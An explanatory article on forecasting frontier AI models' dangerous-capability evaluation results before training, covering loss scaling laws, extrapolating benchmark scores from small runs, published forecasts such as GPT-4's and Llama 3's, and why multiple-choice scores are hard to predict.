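# Forecasting a Frontier Model's Dangerous-Capability Results Before It Is Trained

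## What must be forecast, and when

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build these models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, mainly in cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They do most of this testing on a finished or nearly finished model. Forecasting a dangerous-capability result means estimating it earlier, ideally before the main training run starts, when the company can still change the plan, prepare safeguards or wait.

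Forecasting dangerous capabilities before training is hard because developers don't design a model's abilities one by one. They choose the data, model size and amount of computation, and the abilities result from training. Barnett and Thiergart observed in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described predicting capabilities before training as "a fun guessing game".

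### How a frontier model is made

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many small ones. They vary the data, size or training settings and look at how the results change as the models grow. According to an interview with the head of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, they do this to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big training run, and the useful findings go to the people who decide on those runs.

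Pretraining comes next. The company splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each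 parameter. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes post-training.

Post-training is everything done to the model after that. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), where it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.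 The company evaluates the final model, and usually some earlier versions too.

The start of pretraining is the natural deadline for a warning, because a company can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) noted. Pretraining has also traditionally taken most of the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts its share at 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, but adds that newer methods, such as training models to reason, can now take a significant amount too. A model with a heavy RL stage has a second large commitment later.

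### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could help cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system to prove that it broke in. In biology, evaluators may give one group of novices an AI model and another group only ordinary online resources, then compare their success rates on technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen. For AI research, the evaluation group METR built RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that scores a model against human experts' solutions. All three examples appear in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

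A score on such a test depends on both the model and the effort evaluators put into drawing out its abilities, which they call elicitation. They try better prompts, give the model tools and more time to reason, fine-tune it on the skill in question, or use a version with fewer safety refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later because outsiders find better techniques. So a forecast of the model's score is incomplete unless the forecaster specifies how much elicitation it assumes, and assuming weak elicitation makes the forecast too low.

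Companies compare the results with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. A threshold usually describes a real-world effect, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy a biological weapon, and no single test score is equivalent to that. Automated benchmarks take days to run, but trials with human novices are so expensive that companies may not be able to run them on every model. Forecasters therefore have the fewest past results for the tests that most closely match what the thresholds describe.

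### The loss law

Researchers have learned to forecast pretraining loss best. They measure it on text the model has not seen, by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 13.5%. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law: each multiplication of the compute by ten cut the loss by the same percentage, about 11% with their exponent of 0.050. Their formula had no floor, although they knew that the trend had to level off, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, put the floor in. They wrote the loss as a constant plus one term that shrinks with model size, A/N^α, and one that shrinks with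 data, B/D^β. If a company divides its compute between size and data in the best way, both terms fall at the same rate, with exponent αβ/(α+β), and the formula reduces to

L(C) = aC^(−b) + e

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and e is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and b sets how fast the gap closes. In practice b is small, so multiplying compute by a very large factor may reduce the loss only modestly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

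Suppose a company has trained three small models and wants to predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger than the biggest of them. The numbers are invented, but the procedure is a small-scale version of the usual one.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Gap above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (measured) | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 10^20 (measured) | 2.70 | 1.20 |
| 10^21 (measured) | 2.46 | 0.96 |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 1.99 | 0.49 |

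The loss falls by 0.30 over the first tenfold step and by 0.24 over the next, 0.8 times as much. Under the law, the gap above the floor shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold step, so the factor is 0.8 and b is about 0.097. The first drop of 0.30 is therefore one fifth of the gap at 10^19, so the gap there is 1.50 and the floor e is also 1.50. Three more tenfold steps take the gap from 0.96 to 0.49, so the forecast loss is 1.99.

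Suppose the third measurement was 2.47 instead of 2.46. The same steps then give a forecast of 2.05. An error of 0.01 in one small run has shifted the forecast for the large run by 0.06, which on the original curve is equivalent to cutting the planned run's compute by a factor of about 3.5. Real fits use many more runs, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fitted the formula with separate size and data terms to only the lower-compute runs from the Chinchilla project, then tested it on runs with up to 50 times more compute. The formula had described the full set well, including the largest runs, but it was noticeably less accurate as a forecast, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The paper's own, more elaborate formula forecast more accurately over gaps of up to a thousandfold,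 though in models with at most 2 billion parameters and less than 10^20 FLOP, about a million times below a frontier run.

An extrapolation also depends on how its small runs were trained. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training and normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from the middle of long runs, before the learning rate had fallen. These losses were higher than those of runs planned to stop at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was. To check their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as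 an older DeepMind model, Gopher, but at a quarter of the size and with more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points above Gopher.

Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute, but Chinchilla had more *effective compute*, which is the compute an older method would have needed for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would match a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP that used methods a year older. A forecaster who counts only raw operations will therefore tend to predict too weak a model. The forecast can also be too strong, because companies often train a smaller model on far more data than would minimize loss for the compute. They do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models*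 (2026) explains, but its loss is higher than the curve predicts for its compute.

The law predicts a model's loss, not what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

### From compute to a threshold

A forecaster needs four steps to get from a planned training run to a statement such as "this model will cross our cyber threshold." The first is to predict loss from compute using the loss law.

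The next step, predicting a task score from loss, is less reliable. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a virology or hacking test depends on a small part of what the model has learned. Test scores also have a minimum and a maximum, so a score can stay near the minimum for a long time and then rise steeply while loss keeps falling slowly.

Then the forecaster has to predict a fully elicited agent's score from a task score. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, for example by running code, reading the output and trying again. Small gains per step can have large effects on an agent's success. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 36%. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so this arithmetic is only approximate,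 but it shows why a five-point change in a benchmark score may be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Post-training also affects this link, and the forecaster can't infer from the pretrained model's loss how much RL the company will add.

The last step, from the agent's score to the threshold, relies mostly on expert judgement about what a score would mean outside the test, so a forecaster could predict the score perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model crosses the threshold.

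### Three moments for a forecast

Before pretraining, the company knows the results of its small runs, its own plans for compute and data, and the scores of older models. All four links still have to be forecast. OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's performance at this stage. Forecasting is most difficult at this point but also most valuable, because only a forecast made this early can warn the company before it commits the compute.

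Part-way through pretraining, the company can extrapolate the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training. The learning-rate problem applies here too, because a model in mid-run looks worse than it will once the rate has come down. The company can also test intermediate versions. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who monitor such indicators during training and investigate unexpected jumps, but it calls extrapolating final capabilities from early snapshots challenging. A warning at this stage can allow the company to stop the run and save the remaining compute, or give it time to tighten security around the model.

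After pretraining but before post-training, the company can measure the loss instead of forecasting it. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength at this point. The contribution of post-training remains uncertain, and testing the raw model before any fine-tuning may reveal little about it. Some of that contribution seems predictable, though. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from techniques such as reasoning step by step. By this stage, the company has already used the pretraining compute and somebody could steal the model. It can still limit the RL stage, internal access or the release.

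### How to judge a forecast

The value of a forecast depends partly on what the forecaster knew at the time. A prediction that uses the finished model's own loss, or its scores on other tests, could not have been made before training, however accurate it looks. Barnett and Thiergart add that a forecaster needs to track everything that changes between the old models and the new one, including compute, architecture, data quality and algorithms.

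Another is the forecast's distance, measured either as a multiple of compute or in months. Outsiders often have to use months because companies rarely publish their compute, but a trend over time can break. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

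The size and direction of the forecast's error also matter. Many researchers report a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 2, 2 and 10 percentage points give an RMSE of 6, compared with a plain average of 4.7, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses. RMSE does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low, which matters a great deal for safety. A company may prepare safeguards it does not yet need if the forecast is too high, but it trains a dangerous model without having prepared if the forecast is too low.

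Finally, it matters whether the forecaster recorded the prediction before the result was known. Many studies instead use backtests, which fit a method to older models and score it on later ones that already exist. Li and Maddison's check of the Chinchilla formula was a backtest that extrapolated from small runs across a fiftyfold gap in compute. Backtests are useful and take few resources, but a researcher who can see the answers may choose, even unintentionally, the method that happens to fit them. A preregistered forecast avoids this problem, and a series of them would give a company some reason to trust the next one. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that no such track record existed, and that few generations of models might remain in which to build one before models became dangerous.

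## Forecasts from small training runs: GPT-4's coding score and later tests

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known attempt to predict a large model's abilities from small training runs. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the loss law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It made this prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The HumanEval forecast is more relevant here because it was about what the model could do.

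### The HumanEval forecast

Each HumanEval problem describes a Python function. The model writes the function, and automatic tests check whether it works. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers let it try many times and record its pass rate, the share of attempts that pass the tests.

On a single problem, a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one. Across a group of problems, though, OpenAI found an approximate power law:

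−mean[log(pass rate)] = qC^(−r)

Here C is the training compute, and q and r are positive constants fitted to the small models. In an invented example, the left-hand side is 2.40 for a model trained with a hundred-thousandth of the planned compute, 1.80 with a ten-thousandth and 1.35 with a thousandth. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.75, so three more increases bring it to 0.57 for the large model. These values correspond to pass rates of about 9%, 17% and 26% for the small models and a forecast of about 57% for the large one.

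These averages use the logarithm of each problem's pass rate. If a model passes 90% of the time on one problem and 10% on another, its ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. The logarithm puts a lot of weight on problems the model rarely solves, and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them.

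OpenAI published a chart for the third-easiest bucket and called the predictions there very accurate, but gave no error figure. It reported that the forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

OpenAI used only information available before training, so it could have had this forecast when deciding whether to start. But it registered the forecast after training had begun and before it finished. The forecast is therefore good evidence that the method can work across a thousandfold gap in compute, but weaker evidence that anyone at the company had a forecast before committing the compute.

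Leaving out problems, as OpenAI did, is a bigger difficulty when forecasting dangerous capabilities, because a company mostly wants to know about tasks that its small models can't do, such as a long attack on a corporate network. If none of the small models completes such a task, there are no successes to fit the formula to.

OpenAI warned that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. It first sees examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. It then gets a case with the opposite luck, such as a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, which the person took and won. The correct answer is that taking the bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned the wrong lesson from the examples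 will judge by the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that larger models can become more confident in a misleading pattern like this. Scores on this task had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given a forecast below their scores and far below GPT-4's.

### The plan to register forecasts

OpenAI wrote that it planned to refine its methods and register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Outsiders can check this only if a company publishes its forecasts, preferably with a date that others can verify. OpenAI may have registered forecasts internally for later models, but unpublished forecasts don't add to the public track record.

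Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has preregistered forecasts that others can check. *About Delphi* reports that Marin predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. In spring 2026, Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token, and then began training it. The finished run had a lower loss than predicted, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Marin also uses its small runs to forecast scores on HumanEval, the MMLU exam and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, by first predicting loss and then predicting the score from the loss.

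### From compute to loss to score

Most later work forecasts a benchmark score in two steps. Researchers first predict the model's *task loss*, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct answers in the benchmark. They do this from compute, or from model size and data, much as they would predict ordinary pretraining loss. Then they convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

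accuracy = floor + range × sigmoid(k(L0 − L)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

L is the task loss. The floor is roughly the score from guessing, and the range is the difference between the floor and the highest possible score. L0 is the loss at which the model is halfway up the curve, and k sets the curve's steepness.

Predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, has two advantages. First, task loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays near the guessing level, because accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Second, researchers can use different models for the two steps. To learn how loss falls with compute, they need a series of models trained in the same way, but to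 learn how accuracy depends on loss, they can add any older model whose loss and score they can measure.

Meta used this second advantage for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times the largest of them, to forecast its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Meta used only the small models to fit a straight line to task loss against compute (on a logarithmic scale). For the sigmoid, it added models from the older Llama 2 family, although they were trained on different data and split text into tokens differently.

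Meta reported that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, again without an error figure in the text. This is the most impressive result of its kind for distance, but two things made the forecast easier. First, the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, so by the 6ND rule it took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the sigmoid had to extend to only about 45 times the compute of a model Meta had already tested. Second, the finished Llama 3 model answered most ARC-Challenge questions correctly, by a large margin. This put it on the flat upper part of the curve, where an error in loss makes little difference to the score. It would be much harder to forecast the score on a test where the new model gets only about half the questions right.

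### 104 models and 17 averaged tasks

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test on much smaller models. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. Some were "over-trained", meaning they were trained on a lot of data for their size, as many commercial models are.

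They predicted loss first and got within 0.7% for two large runs, including a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens that took 300 times more compute than all the small runs in the fit. Then they related the loss on general web text, instead of task loss, to the share of benchmark questions that a model got wrong:

error rate = ε − m × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, m and γ come from the fit. When the loss is high, the second term is close to zero, so the error rate is close to its maximum, ε. As the loss falls, the second term grows and the error rate drops.

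Gadre and colleagues used this formula to predict the average error rate over 17 tasks. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, their forecasts took about 20 times less compute than training the model and had relative errors of 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% on the three datasets. If the true error rate is 40%, a relative error of 2.94% is 1.2 percentage points. For the heavily over-trained model, the relative error was 3.6%.

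The forecasts for individual tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, the relative miss was 26% on one dataset and about 80% on the other two. For a true error rate of 30%, an 80% miss means a forecast of either 54% or 6%. The average came out well because misses on different tasks partly cancelled. A company can't rely on that when a threshold concerns a single ability such as hacking, because misses on other tasks don't make the hacking forecast more accurate.

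The accurate forecast of the average also depended on the largest model in the fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters and took a fair amount of compute to train. When Gadre and colleagues removed it, the forecast's error grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. They concluded that forecasting scores takes more compute than forecasting loss.

The choice of tasks also helped, because Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of their 46 tasks on which at least one model of 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points or more. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

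The 39% figure includes tasks that were too hard for such small models, so it isn't a general success rate. Some of the irregularity also came from the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the trend rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but was clean in another team's, which used more answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Still, forecasters of dangerous capabilities will usually face tasks that are too hard for the small models, so the results on all 46 tasks are a better guide for them than the results on the selected 17.

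### Model ladders

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to forecast performance on individual tasks. They trained a *model ladder*, a series of small models that all follow one recipe. The ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of data. They used it to forecast the performance of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

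They predicted task loss from model size and the amount of training data, using the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for pretraining loss. They then predicted accuracy from task loss with a sigmoid. All the small runs in the ladder together used about 1% as much compute as the two target models combined. The largest of these runs used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the targets used roughly 80 and 190 times as much.

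On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets came within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. On four others, including ARC and OpenBookQA (another set of school science questions), the average error was 6.9 points. The badly predicted tasks tended to be noisy, meaning that a model's score varied a good deal for reasons unrelated to its size. Bhagia and colleagues also found that a smaller ladder with fewer models usually gave worse forecasts, so a company can't spend much less on the ladder without losing accuracy.

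A company could use a forecast that is off by 2 points. Whether an error of 7 points is acceptable depends on how close the forecast is to the level that worries the company. A benchmark of a few dozen hacking exercises is likely to be at least as noisy as OpenBookQA, which has hundreds of questions, so the 7-point error is probably the more realistic one to plan for.

### How a small error in loss grows

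The shape of the sigmoid can turn a very good loss forecast into a mediocre score forecast. Take a test on which guessing scores nothing, so that

accuracy = sigmoid(k(L0 − L))

and suppose k = 20. A company forecasts that its model's task loss will be exactly L0, which gives an accuracy of 50%. The real loss turns out to be 0.01 lower. The accuracy is then sigmoid(20 × 0.01) = sigmoid(0.2), or about 55%, so an error of 0.01 in the loss has become an error of 5 points in the score.

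The effect depends on where the model is on the curve. For small errors, the change in accuracy is roughly the error in loss multiplied by k × accuracy × (1 − accuracy). This factor is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 at 50% accuracy but about 0.95 at 95%, where the same 0.01 error in loss moves the score by about 1 point.

An error of 0.01 is small for a real loss forecast. On a loss of 2.5, a miss of 0.2% (Marin's result for its 25-billion-parameter model) is 0.005, which would move the score by 2.5 points at the middle of this curve. A miss of 0.7%, as in Gadre and colleagues' loss forecasts, is 0.0175 and would move it by almost 9 points. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts of a later Marin run's loss with 14 measurements taken before the run crashed about 15% of the way through. Marin's own scaling law, fitted to its smaller runs, missed by 0.058 on average, which would take the score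 in the example from 50% to 76%. These conversions only show the order of magnitude, because Marin's loss is an average over general text and real benchmarks have curves of different steepness.

The errors are also lopsided low on the curve. Suppose the company forecasts an accuracy of 10% and the loss forecast is off by 0.05. The model scores 4% if the true loss is higher than forecast and 23% if it is lower. Even though the loss forecast was equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the error in accuracy is more than twice as large when the model scores higher than forecast, which is the direction that matters for safety.

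The forecaster also has to estimate L0 and k from models that may score close to zero on the test. In the example, small models with losses of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 above L0 score about 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.8%, or about one, three and nine correct answers on a test with 500 questions. One or two lucky answers would noticeably change the fitted curve, and an error of 0.01 in L0 changes the forecast as much as an error of 0.01 in the loss. This is why it helped Meta so much to have older, larger models that were already well up the curve.

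### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters should skip the loss. They fit accuracy straight to training compute:

−log(accuracy) = qC^(−r)

This method is close to OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, except that it averages the score over the benchmark before taking the logarithm. One very hard problem therefore can't dominate the result, and there is no need to sort problems by difficulty. On multiple-choice tests, the method first rescales the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, a score of 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%.

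The Apple team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger on 12 benchmarks. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, the largest of the twelve. On LBPP, a harder coding benchmark where the models scored low, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score.

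Krajewski and colleagues then ran the two-step method on their own data. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two-step forecasts missed by 4.7 points with a sigmoid and 4.4 with a straight line. They attribute the larger misses to the second step magnifying errors from the first. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fit the small runs better than one of the direct formulas did, but it still failed when they extended it to the larger runs.

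They have another reason to prefer the direct route, and it may matter more for dangerous capabilities. The usual task loss needs a known correct answer whose probability the model can calculate. That is easy on a multiple-choice test. When a model writes a program, many programs may be correct, so it isn't obvious which loss to use. The same problem would arise with an agent that has to break into a computer system, but its success rate is simple to record.

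A year earlier, Bhagia and colleagues had instead found that two steps worked better than one in their experiments. The teams used different tasks and extrapolated over very different distances, so the two results don't really contradict each other. The direct formula seems to be more accurate over a factor of 6.7, but these experiments don't show that it would also be more accurate over a factor of 1,000. It can also only use small models that already do better than guessing. If a company's small models all still score zero, the company can at least track their falling loss with the two-step method.

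Krajewski and colleagues also extended their formula to models that get several attempts at each coding problem. In a test with more compute or more attempts than the data used to fit the formula, its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average. This is a modest start on forecasting the effects of elicitation, since allowing extra attempts is one of the simplest ways to improve a model's results.

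| Forecast | Target | Compute compared with the largest run in the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | GPT-4 on most of HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | "very accurate" on the bucket shown; too high on the easiest problems |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 405B model on ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times (about 45 for the sigmoid) | slightly too low |
| Gadre and colleagues | 6.9B model, average of 17 tasks | about 24 times | relative miss of 0.05–2.94%; up to 82% on single tasks |
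| Bhagia and colleagues | 7B and 13B models, 8 tasks | about 80 and 190 times | within 2 points on four tasks; 6.9 points on average on the others |
| Krajewski and colleagues | models up to 17B, 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average; 5.6 at worst |

The forecasts that extrapolated furthest have no published error figure, and they come from companies that chose which charts to show. The academic tests give exact errors, but mostly as averages that omit the direction of the error, so we can't tell from them whether the methods tend to underestimate or overestimate a model's capabilities.

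### One recipe, ordinary benchmarks, small targets

All of these forecasts depend on training the large model with the same recipe as the small ones, including the data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, without the code and mathematics in their main mixture, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics tests. Gadre and colleagues found that their loss forecasts for models trained on English web text often failed on computer code. A company can deal with this more easily than an outsider because it can train a new series of small models on the data it plans to use. But the forecast goes out of date if the team changes the mixture mid-project, for example by adding more security-related code.

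A shared recipe isn't enough if the small models are badly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of training settings they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 settings. One appeared with 64, but it became accurate only with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a poor choice can look like an effect of size. Even after careful tuning, repeated estimates from different samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because they implied very different floors for the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends such experiments for choosing between model designs, but doesn't recommend them for predicting what a large model will be able to do.

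Apart from GPT-4 and Llama 3, the models being forecast were also small. The largest, Bhagia and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, was trained with about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of the compute used for Llama 3. The academic tests cover only pretraining. Gadre and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues both say they did not study post-training, so the forecasts exclude any gains from reinforcement learning.

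The benchmarks include school science questions, everyday reasoning and short programs. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that forecasts are most valuable for tests that are expensive to run and so hard that all the small models score about the same, which is where these methods have the least information to use. General loss may also be a poor guide on such tests. They ranked 18 existing models from different families by loss on general web text, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' true order on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, where 1 would be a perfect match.

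Their alternative is to show the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each step. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, so forecasters can measure its progress before its first success. A combination of such measurements raised the correlation to 0.81. The team also used them early in a training run to forecast scores at a point with 18 times more compute, with about half the error of existing methods. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly trains a neural network to continue a model's score curve from its earlier scores and losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for sigmoid-type laws. But both methods extrapolate from measurements of the model being trained, so the company would get its warning only after training had started.

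## Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Bhagia and colleagues' two-step forecasts came within 2 points of the actual score on some multiple-choice tests and missed by about 7 on others, with the same models and method. Noise explains part of the difference. Another part comes from how evaluators turn a model's probabilities into a score, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks.

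### From a probability to a point

On many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator calculates the score from the probability the model gives each listed option, not from an answer the model writes.

The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is that question's task loss with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives a probability. The model may assign much of its probability to text that isn't one of the answer options, so the evaluator renormalizes by dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the highest probability of any option, and gets no credit otherwise.

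Here are two models answering the same question, with invented numbers. Model B had more training compute than model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3.51 | −2.81 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.025, 0.025, 0.020 | 0.080, 0.040, 0.020 |
| Correct answer, renormalized | 0.30 | 0.30 |
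| Wrong answers, renormalized | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Result | right | wrong |

Model B assigns the correct answer twice the probability that model A does, so its task loss on this question is lower by 0.69. But B also assigns one wrong answer more than three times the probability that A does. After renormalizing over the answer choices, both models give the correct answer a probability of 0.30. Model A splits the rest evenly among the wrong answers and gets the question right, while model B puts 0.40 on a single wrong answer and gets it wrong. A forecaster could have predicted B's task loss perfectly and still been wrong about whether B would answer correctly.

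To find out how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' compute and their results on each question. Using log-probabilities, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions on ARC-Challenge. Exponentiating didn't change this, because these were rank correlations and exponentiating keeps the models in the same order. After renormalizing, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75, and converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers lowered the share again. The correlations weakened in this order in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark and model family they checked, depending on the type of correlation.

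Switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, gives a model partial credit for a near miss. This did little to restore the link between scores and compute, because the Brier score also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong answers.

### Why the errors don't average out

These ups and downs don't necessarily cancel over a whole test. With four options, a model always gets the point if the correct answer's renormalized probability is above 50%, and never does if it is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer 30% on every question could score 100% if it always split the rest as model A did, or 0% if it always split it as model B did. Real tests are less extreme, but the average probability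 of the correct answer still doesn't determine the score.

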